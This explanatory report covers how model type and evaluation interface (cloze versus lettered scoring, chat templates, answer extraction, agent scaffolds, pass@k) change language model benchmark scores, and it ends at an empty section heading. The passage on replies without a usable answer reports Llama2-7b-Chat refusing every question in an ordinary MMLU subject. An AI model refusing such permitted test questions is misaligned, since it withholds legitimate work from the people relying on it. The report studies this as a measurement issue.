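# How model type and interface shape benchmark scores and what the scores mean

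## Types of language model and the parts of a benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items a model gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers and governments use them to judge what the model can do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

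To test a language model, someone has to decide what text it receives, how much it may write, whether it may search the web, and how to score its output. These decisions tend to vary with the type of model, so one benchmark name can cover several rather different tests. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice testing, calls a statement that "model X scores Y" on a given benchmark "generally uninterpretable" without such details.

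### From base model to agent

A language model is a large numerical function that takes a text, split into word pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training sets the numbers inside the function, which are called weights. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of its training. They first trained a base model, which only learns to predict text, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Given a question, a base model continues the text, which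 may produce the answer, a second question or the rest of an exam paper. A base model can have difficulty inferring the task from a short prompt alone (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*), so evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question.

Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. The Olmo team used three methods in succession. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses. Direct preference optimisation takes two responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

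Post-training can produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests in conversation. One example is Olmo 3 Instruct, whose developers tuned it for short, direct responses. Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before its final answer. Olmo 3 Think went through the same three methods as Olmo 3 Instruct, but on data full of such reasoning. In the Olmo family, the instruction-tuned and reasoning models look more like separate branches from the base model than successive stages, though a developer can also turn a model that already follows instructions into a reasoning model. One variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the second stage of text prediction, to prepare the base model for post-training.

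A model cannot open a web page by itself. A tool-using model writes a request in an agreed form, such as a search query, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, acting, receiving the result and acting again until it stops or reaches a limit. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

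The phrase "model type" thus covers both how developers trained the weights and how someone has set them up to run. "Base", "instruction-tuned" and "reasoning" describe training, though "reasoning" also depends partly on setup, because some models have a setting for how much reasoning they write. "Agent" mostly describes setup. "Tool-using" describes some of both, since developers train models to write tool requests but the tools must also be available. The same weights can answer a multiple-choice test in one setup and run as an agent in another.

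A table of results can include two types of model that were scored in different ways. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, scores base models by the probability they give to each candidate solution and instruction-tuned models by the answers they write. Both methods are sensible, but a gap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version would reflect both the extra training and the change of method, and readers could not separate the two effects from the scores alone.

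### The parts of a score

The interface is everything that determines what a model receives and how the evaluator collects its output, from the prompt's wording to the scaffold. A benchmark score depends on the model, the interface, and the system that runs and grades the test.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model | Gives the probabilities from which all output comes |
| Prompt format | Fixes the wording, any solved examples, and whether the answer options appear |
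| Token budget | Caps the text that the model may produce on an item, working included |
| Tools | Give the model access to outside information and programs |
| Scaffold | Supplies an agent's prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules |
| Computing environment | Runs the model and provides the files, programs and network that an agent acts on |
| Grader | Extracts an answer or inspects a result, and turns it into a mark |

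How much a given part matters depends on the others. The research group Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. The implementations differed in their instructions and in their default temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable token. When Epoch AI ran the reasoning model gpt-oss under various prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more variation than between repeated runs of a single implementation. By contrast, Qian and colleagues found that two evaluation setups ranked six small base models largely in reverse order, and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other. The six models shared a design and differed in their Norwegian training text. The setups differed in the prompt format, the metric and the way of averaging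 across tasks, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the prompt format alone. Still, a reasoning model can restate the problem to itself at length before answering, so it plausibly depends less on the exact form of a question than a small base model whose answer comes straight from its probabilities.

An agent's benchmark score depends heavily on its scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on a coding benchmark by up to 15%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark on retrieving data through an unreliable connection. The benchmark's scaffold used fixed rules to retry failed requests, remove duplicate rows, fetch every page of results and assemble the final submission. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100 with this scaffold, but a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8,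 so the models' score is almost no evidence of what they can do. The grader also checked only the form of the submission and never compared the submitted values with the true ones.

There is no settled way yet to choose or report all these parts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards institute NIST issued with a draft guide in January 2026, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

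### One question under six interfaces

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented item: "A hospital prepares a sample of technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, at noon. Roughly what fraction of it remains at noon the next day? (A) one half, (B) one quarter, (C) one sixteenth, (D) one hundredth." The half-life of technetium-99m is about six hours, so the sample halves four times in a day and the answer is C.

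| Interface | What the system receives | What it returns | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question and the word "Answer:", followed by the text of one option; the same again for each of the others | A probability for every token of the option | Combines the probabilities for each option and takes the highest result |
| Lettered | The question, the options with their letters, and the word "Answer:" | Probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token | Takes the most probable letter |
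| Chat | A user's message with the question, the options and a request to end with a letter | A short written reply ending in a letter | Searches the reply for the letter |
| Chat with reasoning | The same message, with a larger token budget | A working of several steps, then a reply | Searches the final reply and ignores the working |
| Chat with search | The same message and a description of a search tool; later, the search results | A query about the half-life, then a reply | Searches the final reply for the letter |
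| Agent | Instructions to read the question from a file and save a letter in another; a terminal; the output of each command | A series of commands, one of which saves the letter | Opens the saved file and compares its contents with C |

Cloze and lettered formats are both forms of likelihood scoring: the model writes nothing, and the evaluator compares probabilities. In the cloze format the basic score of an option *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ after a context *x* is

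log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

All four options here begin with "one", so the comparison depends on the words that follow. "Half" is a much more common word than "sixteenth", and a model may give it a higher probability for that reason alone. The same model might well rank C first in the lettered format, where the prompt shows all the options and the model only has to choose a letter. But that format also requires the model to connect an option's content with its label.

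The item requires the model to recall a half-life and do a small calculation. Under likelihood scoring, the model must do both without writing down any steps. A reasoning model can write "six hours", then "four halvings", and build on each. A model with search can look up the half-life, so a correct reply no longer shows that the model could recall it. If the benchmark is on the web, the search may also return the answer itself. An agent can look up the half-life and do the arithmetic with a calculator program, but it also has to handle files. It fails if it finds the right fraction but saves the words "one sixteenth" where the grader expects a letter. Anthropic's distinction between the transcript of an attempt and its outcome applies here. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

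Which of the six versions of the question is appropriate depends on what the score is for. Allowing search would undermine a test of what a system knows about nuclear medicine, but it makes little sense to withhold search when the aim is to predict how useful an assistant would be to a hospital technician. In either case, two systems that answer correctly through different interfaces do not necessarily have the same ability, because the item may lack measurement invariance, the condition in test theory that equally able test takers have equal expected results on an item.

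### One attempt or several

Because software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same system can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of items a system solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at an item succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

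Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. If one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, and another has an even chance on every item, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. Pass@10 makes sense only where lucky answers are rare, since blind guessing on four-option questions scores about 94%. The score also doesn't show whether anyone could recognise the correct attempt among the ten, which is easy for a computer program with good tests but may not be for medical advice.

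A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately easy prompts, grouped in families of four. The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but averaged only 85.8% on a measure that required consistent success within a family.

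### What a score may describe

A score may describe what the weights could do with the right help. To measure this, the evaluator tries different prompts, budgets and tools in search of the best result, a process called capability elicitation. Success shows that the weights were good enough with that help, but failure is much weaker evidence that they weren't capable, since a better setup may exist that nobody tried. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best result has also partly selected for luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to tune the setup on one set of items and report results on another.

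A score may also describe what a model does in a standard setup that is the same for every model, as in most public rankings. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists the settings for each of the nine benchmarks in its index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, models work in a terminal and a suite of tests checks the result. On HLE-Diamond, they write an answer without tools and a second language model checks it. Six of the nine benchmarks allow tools and three do not, so the overall index score averages over several interfaces. A standard setup makes comparison possible, but it may not suit every model equally well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that works badly with one model is poor evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

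Finally, a score may describe what a deployed system does with the prompts, tools and safeguards that its users get. This can overlap with measuring the best achievable result. Epoch AI, for example, recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products to find out what the most advanced systems can do. But a product can also be designed to do less than its weights allow. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A high score for Mythos on a hacking test would be good evidence of what the shared weights can do, but poor evidence of what an ordinary user could get Fable to do.

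## Scoring base models by the probability they give each answer

A base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with nine more quiz questions. A grader that searched the output for "Paris" would give it a zero, which would be poor evidence about whether the model had learned the fact. Evaluators can put solved examples in the prompt, use likelihood scoring, or do both, as many tests do. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write one.

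Researchers call solved examples "shots", so a five-shot prompt shows five questions with their answers, followed by the question to be answered. From the repeated pattern, the model can predict that a short answer will follow the word "Answer:" and whether it will be a letter or a phrase. *OLMES* uses five examples per benchmark, hand-picked by its developers so that the correct letters are evenly spread. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the form of the task. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) gave models examples from unrelated subjects, or questions so easy that they conveyed little except the layout. The models' ranking on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, changed little. According to *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026), base models typically need examples in the lettered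 format but not in the cloze format, though *Global PIQA* notes that the cloze format can also be difficult for base models without examples.

### From token probabilities to an answer

In the earlier question about technetium-99m, the option "one sixteenth" might consist of two tokens. The software adds the option to the end of the prompt, runs the model over the whole text and reads off the probability the model gave each token of the option. If "one" had a probability of 0.4 and "sixteenth" had a probability of 0.05 after "one", the whole option has a probability of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The formula given earlier adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives −0.92 − 3.00 = −3.91 in natural logarithms (with rounding). A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

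In the cloze format, the model sees one option at a time, so the format can't properly score an option such as "none of the above", whose truth depends on the others. The lettered format avoids this, but many models are biased towards a particular letter or position. The base model Llama2-7b scored 41.8% on MMLU with the answers in their original order, 66.4% when Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer to position A, and 23.4% when they moved every correct answer to D.

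A hybrid format lists the options in the prompt and then scores the full text of each. The technetium prompt would show all four fractions, and the evaluator would compare the probabilities of "one half", "one quarter" and so on. This lets the model compare the options without having to match a letter to its content. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the lettered format generally gave the highest accuracy and the most position bias. They recommended the hybrid as a compromise but conceded that it does not make rankings fully robust.

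### Raw, per-character and prior-corrected scores

Whenever the evaluator scores full answer texts, the options may differ in length and in how common their words are. Every further token lowers the total, so raw log-probability tends to favour short options. Dividing by the number of characters removes most of that advantage. Prior correction addresses common wording. It subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question:

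log P(answer | question) − log P(answer).

The three rules can yield three different answers from the same model. In this invented example, the "prior" is the option's log-probability without the question.

| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Prior | Raw score | Per-character score | Prior-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | −4.0 | −5.0 | **−4.0** | −1.00 | +1.0 |
| Y | 20 | −10.0 | −16.0 | −10.0 | −0.50 | **+6.0** |
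| Z | 10 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | **−0.45** | 0.0 |

Each scoring method ranks a different option first, and the numbers don't show which option is correct. X, the shortest option, has the highest raw score. Z has the highest per-character score, but its log-probability is −4.5 with or without the question. Y has the highest score after prior correction because the question makes it about 400 times more probable (*e*⁶ ≈ 403), although it is still the least probable of the three.

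The choice of rule depends on how the options differ. *OLMES* tried four rules on 15 base models and fixed one for each of ten benchmarks. It uses prior correction for three benchmarks whose answers often contain unusual phrases, such as "whirlpool bath" where a model would more readily produce "bathtub". It uses per-character scoring for five others and raw scores for the remaining two, including BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". Per-character scoring slightly raised some models' BoolQ results, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Fixing one rule per benchmark lowered scores by an average of about one percentage point at most, compared with picking the best rule for every model.

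Another option is to divide by the number of tokens, but models split text into tokens differently. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on training text for many languages, could use token counts because all the models it compared split text in the same way. *Global PIQA*, which compares models from many developers, divides by length in bytes.

### Why accuracy can hide progress

Suppose that over a month of training, the probability a model gives the correct option rises from 5% to 30%, while a wrong option stays at 35%. Accuracy on this item stays at zero until the correct option passes 35%, then jumps to one. These jumps partly even out over a whole benchmark, but accuracy still doesn't reflect steady gains on items the model gets wrong.

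Developers who want to follow training therefore often use the probabilities themselves. The simplest measure, answer probability, is the probability of the correct option. *DataDecide* (2025) tests how well small models predict the best training text for larger ones. Besides answer probability, it uses the correct option's share of the listed options' total probability and its margin over the most probable wrong option. If the correct option has a probability of 2% and three wrong ones have 1% each, the share is 40% and the margin is one percentage point. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related measure, bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer text divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better.

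A rising probability for the correct answer is good evidence that training is having an effect, but weak evidence that the model can do the task yet. The model may only have got better at that kind of wording, in which case the probabilities of the wrong options may rise too. Even a real gain may be far too small for the model to answer correctly. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) recorded when the log-probability of correct answers was halfway from its initial to its final value. Models reached that point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than they acquired the task as measured by accuracy, and their accuracy at that point was typically between 0% and 15%.

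### How the setup can reverse a ranking

A developer choosing between collections of training text may train a small model on each and keep the collection whose model scores best. Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, examined how much that choice depends on the scoring method. They used 26 models of 2 billion parameters each that differed only in their training text. Each model had trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The researchers tested the models on 80 tasks at 11 checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

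The reversed ranking described earlier came from the six Norwegian models. One setup used the cloze format, raw log-probabilities and accuracy, and the other used the lettered format, per-character scores and answer probability. Both setups are defensible, and both used five worked examples. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs in the same order and subtracting the share in opposite orders. It was −0.6 here, so the setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model that fell from first to last was trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, while two models trained on machine translations from English moved from the bottom to the top. A developer using these results to choose training data could therefore have picked either translated text or native web text, depending on the setup.

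Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice, such as the format or the metric, to isolate the effect of that choice. They judged each setup by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. The table shows how often each option beat its alternatives, averaged over these three criteria.

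| Option | Models of 2 billion parameters | Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

By this standard, the first of the two Norwegian setups had the better format for small models but the worse metric, and the second had the reverse. Giving small models five worked examples beat giving them none in 70% of the comparisons. Prior correction worked well for separating small models from chance but poorly for showing steady progress.

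The better format seems to change as models grow, but the evidence for this is thin. The comparison included only three larger models, which had trained on trillions of tokens, so size and amount of training changed together. Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive. Cloze was still the best format overall for the larger models, although the hybrid format came first in Norwegian. More fundamentally, nobody knows the true ranking of these models. A metric that mostly tracked growing fluency might also rise smoothly and rank models consistently, so the criteria can show that a measurement is stable but not that it measures the intended ability.

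### When each format starts to work

*OLMES*, published in 2024 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was an early attempt to settle these choices. At the time, published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, mixed the two main formats under one name. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored about the same in the cloze format, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but in the lettered format they scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

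*OLMES* traced part of the problem to training. It tested one base model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU in both formats as training progressed. The lettered score stayed near chance until about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already above chance. The lettered score later overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The cloze format can greatly understate a strong model's performance. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% without. *OLMES* therefore tests each model in both formats and reports the better result. This treats weak and strong models more fairly than either format alone, but a table may then compare one model's cloze score with another's lettered score. A model whose best format changes during training may also seem to improve faster after the change.

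Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked individual facts instead of whole benchmarks. They tested 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments musicians play, with each fact posed in six forms. They counted a fact as retrievable in a form once the correct answer's first token had a high enough probability, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings. They counted a form as working once at least a quarter of the facts were retrievable in it.

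The model could complete a sentence ("The capital city of France is") and fill in a blank from about 70,000 training steps. It could answer open questions at 85,000 steps and multiple-choice questions with numbered options at 99,000, about two checkpoints after sentence completion. It could not say which of two answers was wrong until 868,000 steps, and it could judge a statement true or false only at the checkpoint after the final stage of text prediction, which used long documents. The prompts may explain some of the delay, since every format except plain completion began with an instruction, and a base model has had no special training to follow instructions.

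Before step 100,000, the model could already retrieve at least a quarter of these facts by completion. An evaluator who used only true-or-false statements might still have concluded at step 500,000 that the model lacked them. A score near chance shows that a model can't yet pass a test in that form. To conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, the evaluator would also need to see it fail in other forms, including those closest to its training.

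Elhelo and colleagues tested whether the model had the facts all along and was only missing the format. If all forms drew on one shared store of facts, a fact that the model could retrieve in one form should appear in every other form that already worked. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it did not appear on time. Facts that had emerged in sentence completion usually appeared in other forms when expected, but facts that had emerged in multiple choice often didn't, perhaps because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

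In a separate experiment on an instruction-tuned model, they found small sets of internal components that mattered mainly for one fact in one form. Disabling such a set reduced accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the form, and changed accuracy on other facts and forms by at most 8%. So "the model has this fact" may be too simple. The model may be able to complete the sentence about Paris but be unable to use the fact to check someone else's claim, and for many purposes checking claims is the ability that matters.

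### Choosing a format for a benchmark

The best format also depends on the questions. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% in the lettered format and 41.5% in the cloze format. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, they averaged 34.4% in the lettered format and 70.8% in the cloze format. Scoring a continuation is almost exactly what text prediction trains a model to do, while many science questions contain the phrase "which of these" and make little sense without the options.

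Up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but often did not close them. In *OLMES*, by contrast, strong models given five examples scored as well with lettered answers as with cloze on HellaSwag, and better on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The models may explain the difference, since *OLMES* reported this result only for the strongest ones it tested.

Lee and colleagues also trained a program to choose the format for each item. On PIQA it beat the better single format by an average of 7.4 points, which they take as a sign that fixed formats miss some of the models' ability. But the program's input included the position of the correct answer, so it could have learned to choose the lettered format whenever the correct answer was in the position the model tends to pick. The gain is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability.

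The choice of format can reverse a conclusion about trustworthiness. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight small instruction-tuned models before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory. For the multiple-choice tests, they scored the models like base models, on plain text without a chat layout. One test, HaluEval, requires a model to choose a correct answer over a made-up one. Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits per weight raised its accuracy on this test by 9.8 points with length-adjusted cloze scores and by 0.8 points with raw cloze scores. In the lettered format, it lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 points when the researchers averaged over both orders of the options.

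This case was extreme, but the two formats disagreed generally. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with the cloze format and those measured with the lettered format had a correlation of only 0.10. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation could have been about 0.77. Position bias explains only part of the gap. Compression did change which position the models favoured, but the correlation was still only 0.13 after the researchers had put every option in every position. By contrast, when they measured refusals from written responses, every detection method showed that 4-bit compression made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

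Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models and advise evaluators to trust an effect only when several ways of normalising the scores agree on it. They had no independent measure of the true effect on the multiple-choice tests, so their results are stronger evidence that the formats disagree than of which format is right. They also advise evaluators to save the raw score of every option, because the chosen answers alone are not enough to rescore the test under a different rule.

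## Scoring instruction-tuned models by the answers they write

Evaluators usually test an instruction-tuned model by letting it write an answer and grading the text, often without giving it worked examples. They do this because chatbot users read the reply and never see the probabilities behind it. Evaluators may also be unable to get those probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, reports that outside users could get the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but none from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or two reasoning models.

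Suppose an evaluator asks a tuned model the earlier question about technetium-99m. Software wraps the question in a chat template and may add a system prompt. The model then writes a reply, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. A problem at any of these steps can cause the model to be marked wrong, even if it can recall the half-life and do the arithmetic.

### The chat template, the system prompt and the wording

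A chat template is a fixed layout with special markers that show who is speaking. One marker opens the user's turn, which contains the question. More markers close that turn and open the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. Each family of models has its own markers, and post-training teaches the model to reply when they appear. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice testing, these markers were the only difference between the prompts for base and tuned models.

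If an evaluator leaves the markers out or uses another model family's, the model receives input that post-training didn't prepare it for, and it may continue the text as a base model would. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons the same open model can score differently depending on which company runs it.

Even a missing space in a template can affect a model's score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found that the templates of two older models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, ended without the space that normally comes before an answer. On all 64 test prompts, Falcon's most probable first token was a space or a line break. A model that writes freely can produce the space and then the answer, but scoring only the first token misses the answer.

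The system prompt is a set of general instructions that comes before the conversation. Chat products have long ones, while a request through a developer's programming interface (API) has none by default. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. Accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks was 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. The gap reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

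To test whether system prompts explained the accuracy gap between the websites and the API, the researchers added publicly circulated copies of the prompts to API requests for five systems. Repeated runs then agreed less often, much as they did on the websites. But the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The cause remains unknown, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may run different model weights on the API and the websites.

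Prompt wording seems to matter little for at least some reasoning models. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond. One ends its prompt with "Let's think step by step", two require a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter, and the fourth asks only for the letter. Across prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, a difference of about 12 of the 198 questions. A score near 77% on so few questions has a standard error of about three points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Wording is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on this model's score, but an effect of two or three points could have gone undetected.

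Epoch AI also compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own results. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was significant, so any differences in setup had little effect on these scores.

### Replies without a usable answer

Some replies contain no answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so it scored zero there when they graded its text. That score fairly describes what a user would have got, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't tell the options apart, because safety training can make a model refuse such questions.

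A model can also reach the token limit before it finishes its answer. *Global PIQA* allowed 2,048 tokens per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models exceeded their budget on about 1% to 3% of responses, mainly in languages with few digital resources, and *Global PIQA* reran those questions with a lower reasoning setting. Marking the unfinished answers wrong would have penalized the models for the length of their reasoning.

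More often, the reply contains an answer in a form the evaluator didn't expect. The model may write "one sixteenth" instead of "C", put the letter in bold, or open with "Sure!" and give the answer at the end.

### Extracting the answer and comparing it with the key

Evaluators usually extract answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "answer is" followed by a letter. *ABCD* (2026) used a series of these patterns on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The first pattern worked on more than 95% of replies from most models but only about 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

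When the first pattern finds no answer in a reply, evaluators often try looser patterns, which can introduce new errors. If its earlier patterns fail, the standard MMLU-Pro code accepts the last stand-alone capital letter from A to J, which could be the pronoun "I".

Number formats can cause similar scoring errors across languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a public parser for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The parser treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops trailing zeros, so it would turn the German "1.500", which means 1,500 in English notation, into 1.5. A model could therefore seem worse at mathematics in German than in English because of the parser alone.

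Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much this kind of grading distorts scores. They asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, on 15 benchmarks. They graded the replies with regular expressions and simple matching rules, then compared the results with a large language model's verdicts, which had matched those of human graders 97.5% of the time. The table shows how much the rules changed some models' measured accuracy, in percentage points.

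| Model | Type of task | Total change | From extraction | From comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Llama-3 70B often didn't follow the requested format in mathematics, so the program couldn't find its answers. Qwen-3 32B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 23 points at the comparison step. Exact matching marks "C) one sixteenth" wrong when the expected answer is "C", and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues often found replies that followed the format but were too wordy to match. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose six.

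A common repair is to use a more flexible grader only when extraction fails, but this helps only a little. On multiple-choice tasks, simple rules gave the right verdict on 88.8% of replies. Adding a small trained grader for the replies that the rules couldn't parse raised this to 90.5%, and using that grader for every reply raised it to 97.7%. Most of the errors came from answers that the rules had extracted but wrongly rejected.

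*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European model, describes a similar reversal. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when answers were graded with regular expressions, but lower when humans graded them. The report argues that formatting should count in tests of instruction-following and shouldn't unduly affect other scores. This seems right for a test of knowledge, although a company that feeds replies straight into another program may care about a score that combines knowledge and formatting.

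### Why the first token can mislead

Scoring a tuned model in the lettered format by the first token of its reply is one way to avoid extraction. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this method on six Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models. They compared the most probable letter with the answer the model went on to write, using a trained classifier to identify that answer.

Llama2-7b-Chat's written answers disagreed with its first-token answers on 51.4% of MMLU questions, but the two methods' accuracies differed by only about 6 points, at 41.0% for written answers and 34.9% for first tokens. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the methods disagreed on 10.2% of questions and gave almost equal accuracies. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement exceeded 60% for Llama2-7b-Chat, partly because it often refused to answer. Telling a model to start with a letter usually reduced the disagreement but did not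 remove it. When the prompt included a sample layout that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers introduced typos or reordered the options, except with Mistral, where the two were about equally stable. The gap in accuracy was largest for Gemma-7b, which scored 50.8% by written answers and 30.2% by first tokens. This model usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its choice of letter came after the first token.

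Tuning can make the opening of a reply very predictable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on GSM8K problems, the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5%. Forcing it to start with other tokens among its 20 most likely barely changed its accuracy. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell when it started with less probable tokens. The tuned model's first-token probabilities therefore mostly reflected how it usually phrases its openings.

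The simplest form of the problem may no longer affect newer models. Guo and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models plain lettered questions on 240 passages, and the most probable option matched the written answer whenever they could extract one. Scoring by the most probable option failed when the prompt contained a second question. In that experiment, the model saw a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. It had to predict how many of 100 readers who had only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

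On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter from A to D, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, but a scorer that compares only them would still have returned a normal-looking prediction. Guo and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check the total probability of the permitted answers and to read the model's unrestricted output.

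### Confidence and accuracy

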